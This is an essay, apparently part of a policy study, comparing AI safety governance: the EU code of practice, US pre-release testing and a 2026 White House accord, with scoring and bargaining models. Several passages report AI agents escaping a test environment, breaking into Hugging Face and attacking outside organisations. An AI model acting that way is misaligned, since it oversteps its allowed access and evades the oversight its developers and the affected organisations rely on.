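The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office focuses on whether signatories follow the code. A lab that doesn't sign has to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the code's, so even a lab that rejects the code may end up measuring itself against it.

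Such a lab may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Following the code isn't conclusive evidence of obeying the Act, so a lab that signs can still be found in breach. The European Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year while they put the measures in place. But the AI Office had no power to fine anyone that year, so a lab that didn't sign gave up little. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

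### How the text changed

The Commission began the drafting process in July 2024 and appointed thirteen independent experts to lead it. More than 1,400 people from industry, universities, civil society and national governments took part, sending in over 1,600 written submissions and attending 40 workshops. The labs were a few participants among many, and none had a veto. Each decided whether to sign only after the experts had finished.

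The labs still had some leverage, because a code that no large lab signed would have left the AI Office to assess each company's methods from scratch. But the Act's duties were going to begin on 2 August 2025 with or without a code, which weakened the labs' position. According to *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025), the code was due on 2 May and came out ten weeks late. That left labs 23 days to read it before the duties began.

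The provision on outside testing is the clearest example of how the text changed. The first draft, from November 2024, required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted by The Decoder, and named the AI Office and outside evaluators as possible testers. The Decoder pointed out that the Act doesn't provide for such audits.

The final text kept the duty to get outside evaluation but added two exemptions, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises. A lab may skip the evaluation if it has shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

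The first exemption is fairly narrow. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the new model to score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The lab must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. A cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a lab's most capable model yet probably could not. The comparison model can be almost any that was on sale before July 2025, even if nobody outside the lab ever tested it. The second exemption is easier to abuse, because qualified evaluators are scarce and the lab decides when it has searched hard enough for them, though it must justify that decision to the AI Office.

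The final text also requires labs, after release, to give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on sale, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Labs may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* supports the evaluation duty and notes that many labs' published reports on their models left out safety evaluations entirely.

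The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, also dropped key performance indicators and tightened reporting duties instead. The final chapter has 10 commitments on safety and security, down from 16 in the draft, but the reduction may mean little, since the drafters were also simplifying the structure. Dropping the indicators probably matters more, because outsiders have to devise their own, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments.

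It is hard to tell who pressed for these changes. The European Commission credited the third draft's improvements to feedback on the second, without singling out any company. The exemptions from outside testing help labs, so labs had the strongest reason to ask for them.

Another explanation is legal. The Commission says the code can't create duties beyond those in the Act, and the chairs who drafted the chapter later mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". If the experts had demanded much more than the Act, a lab could have refused to sign and complied with the Act in some less demanding way. The Act therefore raised what labs would accept and limited how much the code could require of them.

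### When a lab must stop

Like the Seoul commitments, the code lets each lab set its own thresholds. A signatory defines measurable levels of capability, called "systemic risk tiers", and at least one must be a level its model has not reached. The lab describes which safeguards each tier requires and when it expects to reach the next one. It may develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding, and where necessary withhold the model, restrict its use or recall it.

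The code limits the lab's discretion in ways that the Seoul text does not. Every signatory with an advanced model must define tiers for four risks:

- weapons, meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of the public or of important decision-makers.

OpenAI made its tests for disinformation optional three months before the code came out. As a signatory, it has to assess manipulation whether or not its own framework includes that risk.

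A lab must also add a safety margin, in case its tests understate what the model can do or its safeguards fail. It must send the AI Office its unredacted framework and a report on each model explaining why the risks are acceptable. The Seoul text doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company will see this reasoning.

The code's rule on when a lab may go ahead with a model makes no exception for what competitors do, so a signatory may not lower its safeguards because a rival is careless. The security duties, however, depend on what other companies release. A lab need not protect a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. As stronger downloadable models are released, more of the labs' older models become exempt.

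The code is also flexible about internal supervision. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that a signatory must have someone check its risk management and report to the board, but can choose who does it.

### Reporting accidents

The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and earlier commitments contained nothing like them. The deadlines count from when the lab learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

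| What the model helped to cause | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The lab then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

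The rules faced a test in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, 高 reported. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true, since a notification to the AI Office would not necessarily reach members of parliament.

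It is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, a question raised by Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The code's wording is broader, because signatories promise to report incidents throughout a model's life, including development before sale. If a court read the Act narrowly, OpenAI and Anthropic would have promised more than the law requires.

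A lab that had not signed could then argue that it did not have to report to the AI Office. This matters for Meta, whose models were also involved in a hacking incident, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission might answer that the code only spells out what the Act already requires.

### Who signed and who refused

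In early August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. The Commission now lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, plus xAI, which signed part of it. All the companies Kroet named, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, are still listed. Fewer than half of the 20 labs that signed the Seoul commitments signed any of the code.

| Position on the code | Seoul signatories | Number |
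|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | 8 |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI | 1 |
| Did not sign | 01.AI, G42, Inflection, Magic, Meta, MiniMax, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 11 |

Some of the 11 may have had little reason to sign, because a company that sells no general-purpose model in Europe has no duties to show it is meeting. TechInformed noted that the first list included no Chinese companies.

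Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul. Under the code, a signatory whose model poses systemic risk must give the AI Office its framework within five business days of approving it. If Mistral's models fall into that group, the law makes this duty harder to ignore than the Seoul promise.

According to Khayat, Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out, that it would not sign. It argued that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI. Meta may have expected weak enforcement, or thought its lawyers could prove compliance without the code. It probably wasn't trying to avoid writing a safety framework, because it already had one.

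xAI rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, and TechInformed reports that it accused the code of "overreach". It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on both subjects. By signing the safety chapter, xAI accepted more than it had written into its own framework, which has no conditions for halting development. One possible reason is that the safety chapter leaves the tiers to the lab, while copyright rules affect the data that every model needs. xAI also faced the kind of separate pressure that prediction 2 mentions, in the form of a law that applied anyway.

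### What refusal has cost Meta

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the requests, the office assumed that companies had either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Borak reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests.

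Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the questions covered how labs protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Some labs did not receive the questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Avoiding the questions could be an advantage of signing, but Virkkunen did not say which labs received them. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had.

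The signatories have had more visible trouble than the non-signatories. Euronews reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both labs in November how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU, and what the labs had changed since.

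Signing has not guaranteed cooperation either. Earlier in 2026, IAPP reported that Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Claude Mythos model. The company had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its new models. A Commission spokesperson responded by pointing to the powers that would begin in August, not to Anthropic's signature.

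The rules on fines are the same for labs that signed the code, such as Google, and labs that did not, such as Meta. Draft procedures would let each of six investigative steps restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine against any lab under these rules.

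Sixteen months after its refusal, Meta has suffered no publicly known penalty for it. The company may have had extra paperwork that outsiders can't see. It could also be penalized later, for instance if the AI Office finds that its own measures fall short and it can't defend them in court by citing the code.

The AI Office's capacity will partly determine that. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The chairs had called for a safety unit of 100 and a total of 200 people working on the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's first months of enforcement will decide whether labs take the code seriously.

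### Whether the code is voluntary

Bertuzzi reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The accusation has some basis, because labs must obey the Act whether or not they sign, and the Commission has told them that those that don't may face more questions. A lab with models to sell would find this hard to ignore.

Meta refused to sign the code and still sells its models, and xAI signed only part of it. Signatories can also leave. But labs in the EU can choose only how to show compliance, which is less choice than they had in Washington, where they could decide whether to accept any duties.

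The code can show what labs will sign when refusing doesn't free them from a law, which is the comparison needed to test prediction 1, but it can't show that they will volunteer for strict terms. The EU adopted the Act before drafting of the code began, so the evidence of a serious legal threat doesn't come from the code's own wording. In the model for AI labs, p is already 1, although enforcement remains uncertain.

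The law also reduces free-riding of the kind Dawson and Segerson describe. A lab that stays out of the code remains under the Act, so the labs that sign have less reason to worry that it will undercut them. Meta's refusal neither stopped the code nor weakened its text, because nobody needed Meta's consent. This fits prediction 2.

The code differs from its counterparts in more than its legal backing. Independent experts wrote it over a year, while the White House worked out its text with the labs in ten weeks. Either difference alone could have produced a stricter text. The labs had also published safety frameworks by then, which gave the experts something to copy. Part of the code's strength may therefore come from work the labs had already done voluntarily.

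The public largely cannot see how well labs follow the code. Labs send full reports to the AI Office but must publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what labs declare about themselves. They urged the EU to develop ways to verify labs' claims about computing use and test results.

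### Strength score

The code's safety and security chapter scores 8 out of 10, three points more than the Seoul commitments. Its duties get 2 points because they name measures and set deadlines, including one for each kind of incident report. The limit gets 1 point because labs still define their own risk tiers, though they must justify them.

Outside checks score 2 because the AI Office, which no lab chose, receives each lab's reports and can ask for more material. Disclosure scores 2 because the code specifies what goes into those reports and who receives them. Breach and exit score 1 because the code has no penalty of its own, but a lab that leaves may face more questions, and the AI Office decides how many.

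A stricter reader might give outside checks only 1 point, lowering the total to 7, because labs pick the evaluators who test their models. Counting the Act's fines as part of the code would raise the total to 9.

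## Government testing of US models before release

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a lab's models under the AI Act. US federal officials have no comparable power, so they have had to ask labs for access. Labs began to agree in 2024, although Congress had passed no law on AI safety.

### The 2024 agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department's standards agency (NIST), announced separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each lab would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The announcement mentions no duty for the labs to follow the suggestions and no power for the institute to delay a release.

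The Trump administration kept the agreements but renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements, and CAISI renegotiated the first two. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models themselves could do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which a lab would find hard to arrange alone.

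### Executive Order 14409

In late April 2026 White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for a more formal review. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not be able to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In May the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller lab Reflection AI on a planned executive order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026).

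A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days to review a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The government therefore got 16 of the 76 disputed days, or about a fifth. An even split would have set the limit at 52 days. The government's share is only a rough measure of its bargaining power, because either side may have exaggerated its opening demand.

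The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking. They had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

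The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A lab can use it to ask whether a model it is developing is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may get the model even later.

The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, whereas a Senate bill would require 45 days' access. The order also gives officials no instructions for what to do if a test goes badly. Labs disagree about what should happen in that case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two proposals from around the time of the order. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, while Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse one.

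### Pressure from existing powers

The order left the government's other legal powers intact. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of them to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reported that officials were worried about a possible way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice and no workable way to sort users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

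De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted 19 days, although the administration approved a limited release of the stronger model on 26 June. At the revenue rate Anthropic reported for the following quarter, 19 days of sales are worth about $3.5 billion, and the two models would have earned part of that.

In the same month, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI agreed and called its decision voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited release. It told DW, the German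 broadcaster, that it was working with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

This review took place before the framework existed and had no published criteria. De Mooy thinks labs probably cooperated because they expected to be worse off if they resisted.

### The secret framework

In July the Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House moves toward voluntary AI model review framework* (2026). Neither the draft nor the edits are public, so outsiders cannot tell what the labs changed.

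The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through it three days later with staff from companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House does not plan to publish the text. The order classifies the threshold for covered models but not the framework. An official told Axios that the government need not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

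Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed on the August meetings who spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). The table combines their account with the order and De Mooy's list of open questions.

| Subject | What is known | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | What either phrase means, and the NSA's threshold |
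| Length of review | Up to 30 days | When the period starts, whether officials can extend it, and what happens if they run out of time |
| Protection of the model | Secure storage, limits on staff access and detailed access logs | What follows if the government leaks a model |
| Trusted partners | The lab and the government choose them together | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |
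| Results | Officials from several agencies take part in the review | Who sees the results, whether they can delay a release, and how a lab can appeal |

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the test more realistic and shortens the time an unfinished model spends outside the lab, but it leaves the lab little time to fix any problems the testers find.

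The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Testing these before release would be especially useful, because a developer can't recall weights that others have copied. The exclusion may reflect lobbying, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, met Trump the week before the briefing. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes another explanation from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution. He thinks the administration fears a few closed labs dominating AI more than it fears Chinese competition.

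Excluding open developers, whatever the reason, made agreement easier. Under the toughest-firm principle, a framework that they also had to accept would have been weaker for everyone. Leaving them out allowed stricter terms for closed labs but put no duties on open developers.

### Who has used it

The clearest public case is the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra, the first model the lab rated "critical" for its hacking abilities. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). It is unclear whether the review delayed the model or led OpenAI to change it.

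The framework's secrecy makes it hard to tell which other labs have used it. Five labs also have agreements with CAISI, so a government test of a new model may fall under those instead. Google, for example, gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, before officials had finished the framework.

Meta was not one of the five. In July, Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, called it the last major holdout on government reviews. Meta sent staff to the August briefing, but that doesn't mean it submitted a model.

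### What labs get in return

Giving outside testers access to a model is a relatively small burden for a lab. The lab has to protect a valuable model while outsiders use it, and it may have to wait up to 30 days. The actual delay is shorter if the review overlaps with the lab's own final tests.

In return, the lab gets expert testers, some with access to classified information, and officials must follow rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. The lab also gains standing with the government, a large customer. The executive order directs the cybersecurity agency to help federal and state bodies, rural hospitals and community banks get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A lab whose model has already been reviewed would presumably find it easier to sell to these customers.

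All of this is part of the signing benefit w, which can support an agreement even without the threat of a law. In the illustrative model, if there is no chance of a law and the two sides split the gain evenly, benefits worth 4 points lead to a safeguard level of 2. This fits the 2024 agreements well, which two labs signed separately with no law backing them, and explains why the terms were mild.

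By the summer of 2026 a lab could also hope that joining the review would help it avoid what had happened to Anthropic. Suppose a forced shutdown would lower a lab's payoff by 12 points, and joining cuts the chance of one from 30 per cent to 10. Joining is then worth another 2.4 points, and a lab with a w of 1 will accept safeguards up to 3.4. A 20 per cent chance of a new law would have the same effect. The government therefore had a credible threat even though Congress had not passed a law.

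The value of this protection is uncertain. Anthropic had been giving the Commerce Department's testers access to its models for almost two years when the department issued its June directive. Officials can also punish a lab through procurement. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards, yet the NSA kept testing the company's Mythos model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). A government may struggle to carry out its threats for long against a lab whose model it wants so much.

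Two legal and business commentaries doubt that labs can really refuse. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* expects participation to be close to mandatory in practice, because refusal could bring national security scrutiny and damage a lab's reputation. TechTarget raises the same doubt about companies that hold or are bidding for federal contracts.

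Britain's experience suggests that a government's bargaining position affects whether labs agree to testing. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. The British government buys less from American labs than Washington does, and it can't use export controls to stop them selling a model. Anthropic may have had other reasons, so this refusal doesn't prove that bargaining power was the cause.

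### What secrecy does to the bargain

Some details should stay secret for good reasons. A published list of the hacking skills that trigger a review would show attackers what the government worries about, and labs may be more willing to hand over models without safeguards if nobody will publish the results. De Mooy accepts this argument for test methods but not for the whole framework. She points out that the government has long published its export-control thresholds, such as the strength of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

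Review results may now be harder to see. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tests, according to De Mooy. CAISI had published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek.

Keeping the text secret reduces the reputational part of the exit cost e. Suppose a lab that breaks a published promise loses 2 points with customers and the press and 1 point with officials. If no law is likely, the lab will keep the promise up to a level of 3. If the text is secret, customers and journalists can't recognise a breach, so the lab will keep the promise only up to a level of 1. Officials could still punish a breach, but they might overlook one by a lab whose models they need.

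Secrecy weakens the benefit of signing less than it weakens the penalty for not signing. As De Mooy notes, a company could advertise that its model had completed the government's review, although customers would not know what the review required. But a lab that skipped the review could say that its model fell below the threshold, and nobody outside the process could check.

Secrecy also favours the labs that helped edit the text. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. They argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest labs while others have to guess at the rules (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had already pointed out that companies left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

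Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill to put oversight in civilian hands, wants that oversight to happen where it "can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Five Democratic senators had separately pressed the administration on what they called its "unpredictable approach", Fortune (2026) reported. If such pressure produces a law, labs may have done less to prevent it with a secret arrangement than they would have with a public promise.

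### Strength score

The public wording of the order scores 3 out of 10. The full framework can't get a definite score while its text is secret.

| Question | Score on public wording | Reason | What the secret text could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and dated duty | 1 | "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum | 2 if it fixes a period |
| Limit at which a lab must stop | 0 | The threshold triggers a review, not a halt | Unknown |
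| Outside checks | 1 | The lab does not choose the testers but decides whether to submit a model | 2 if participants must submit every covered model |
| Disclosure | 1 | The lab gives access but need not hand over its own test results | 2 if it lists what labs must report |
| Cost of breach or exit | 0 | The order sets no penalty | Unknown |

If the secret text includes all three possible improvements, the total score rises to 6. A rule on when a lab must stop, or a penalty for breach, would raise it further, but neither appears in the leaked accounts. The threat of export controls doesn't count towards the score because it comes from a separate legal power, although it may do more than the wording to keep labs in the process.

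## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page statement on AI safety at the White House. Its text is public, unlike that of the review framework officials finished in August. Its formal title is *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, and Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), carrying a report by the Indian news agency ANI.

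"Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but the accord uses it for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Trump prefers the term. On the day of the signing, he issued an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with it in official usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

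### What the companies promised

Most of the accord describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

| Layer | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways |
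| Internal team | Give a team the power to make sure the controls work as intended and the company fixes any problems |
| Outside audit | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator, which assesses whether the controls work as intended |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they find |

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. Managers run the controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm does its own audit, and a board committee hears from all of them. But for listed companies, the law requires the outside audit, sets its standards and requires that investors be given the auditor's opinion, and the accord has no equivalent rules.

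The accord uses "should" for all four layers. ANI's report uses "required" and "mandates", which makes them sound like legal duties. The accord's final sentence is firmer, with the signatories writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But they set no date for hiring an auditor or forming a committee, and they don't say how often audits should take place.

The phrase "as intended" also limits what the outside audit can achieve. The company designs the controls, so it decides what they are intended to do. If a lab builds a monitoring system to catch half of all attempts to misuse a model, and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the system works as intended, though half may be far too few.

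Each company chooses its own auditor. The findings go to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish them or send them to the government. No finding obliges a company to delay a model. The accord also has no competitor clause, but a company with no duty to stop does not need one. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the announcement came with no enforcement mechanism.

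The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as their models improve. They wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", and that they would carry them out whether or not a law required it. On this point the accord is stronger than the White House commitments of 2023, which the companies intended to keep only until similar regulations came into force. But "these steps" are the four layers, so a law based on that sentence would cover how companies organise their own checks.

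### What was likely without a deal

Public pressure on the labs was unusually strong. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security test. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some lab leaders, above all Amodei, had also been calling for slower development.

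This pressure hadn't brought a federal law much closer. Trump opposed legislation and Congress was at an impasse, according to Duball. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas of an earlier House task force on AI. State legislatures were more active, but Duball found that they concentrated on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. California's SB 53 is an exception, but it applies to labs whether or not they sign anything in Washington.

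On the same day, the Senate came closest to acting. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, had a bill that would give the government access to models before release and require companies to report incidents. The Senate can pass a bill without a vote if nobody objects, but one objection blocked Warner's.

| Subject | Warner's bill | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to new models | 45 days before release | None |
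| Reports of incidents | Within 30 days, or 72 hours in some cases | Reports to the company's own board committee, with no deadline |
| Legal force | Binding if it became law | Voluntary |

Warner's terms were not extreme. Trump's executive order in June had already set up voluntary reviews of up to 30 days. The EU's code of practice gives labs 2 to 15 days to make a first report on a serious incident, so a 30-day limit is slow by comparison. The bill differed from these arrangements mainly in that American labs could not have declined its terms.

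One objection is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. But in an ordinary debate, it would probably have needed 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster and, if Trump had vetoed it, two thirds of each chamber. So there was little chance that labs would soon face such a law, even after the summer's incidents.

Signing the accord cost labs much less than Warner's bill would. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter. An internal team and an outside auditor might together cost $100 million a year, probably a high estimate, which equals about 13 hours of that revenue. If a new model would raise sales by a tenth, delaying it by 45 days would cost more than $800 million. Warner's access rule would cost less than that where the government's tests overlapped with the lab's own, but the difference is large enough to explain why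 labs would rather hire auditors.

For some companies, the signing benefit w was probably large. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. The government had also forced it to shut down its two best models in June, and Trump's supporters were suspicious of Amodei. Appearing beside the president was an easy way to reassure investors and officials. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding that week, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so controls on frontier models would restrict little of its business.

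Trump also had something to gain. In the illustrative model, a government would welcome a law if the talks failed, so it has a reason to hold out for a strict agreement. A president who opposes legislation has no such reason. With p = 0.2 and w = 1, if a law is worth nothing to the president, his minimum falls from 2 to 0 and the even split falls from 2.7 to 1.7, even though a law is just as likely. Hansen's warning about politically biased regulators fits this case.

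### The argument over the accord

Supporters and critics mostly agree on what the accord contains but disagree on whether it is a step toward stricter rules or a substitute for them. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as an achievement in itself and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu.

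The libertarian Cato Institute cautiously welcomed the accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. The accord's main practical advantage is flexibility. It describes who should check the controls but leaves the tests open, so it won't go out of date when models acquire new abilities, as a law with a fixed list of tests might.

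The accord's range of signatories also counts in its favour. All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but no earlier public safety agreement with the US government had included them all. xAI had not signed the 2023 White House commitments. Meta and Nvidia had stayed out of the EU's code of practice, and neither had a CAISI testing agreement. An accord that both have signed may at least give later negotiators a common starting point.

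Trump defended self-policing by telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. This argument is weak, because the government's own testers at CAISI had been doing so for two years.

Probably the most damaging criticism comes from Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A lab could hire a competent, independent auditor and ask it to look only at the controls on one released model. That audit would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test.

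Critics also object that the companies drafted the text themselves, which makes it closer to a joint pledge than to a negotiated agreement. The companies will also pay the auditors, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, but the law limits it by making auditors answerable to regulators and investors. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks, according to Duball.

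The warnings inside OpenAI suggest what the accord might change. Under it, the teams that run a lab's controls report to independent directors, so a warning that executives ignored could reach people with the authority to overrule them. That would be an improvement at a company without such a channel. But OpenAI's board had set up an independent safety committee in 2024, and the break-in still happened. Independence may also mean less at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who resisted him.

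### After the signing

Trump called the accord "morally binding", a fair description since nobody enforces it. Unenforced promises can still hold, as most did in the Arizona experiment. The six chief executives and founders signed by name, beside their rivals, so some of them may feel personally obliged to keep the accord. How long that sense of obligation lasts will depend on who is running each company when a safeguard becomes expensive.

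The accord's text sets no penalties, but some may exist outside it. The Federal Trade Commission could investigate a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, as it could have done under the 2023 commitments. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI models, he left out the commission and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Those agencies are better suited to catching criminals than to checking whether a company has kept its commitments.

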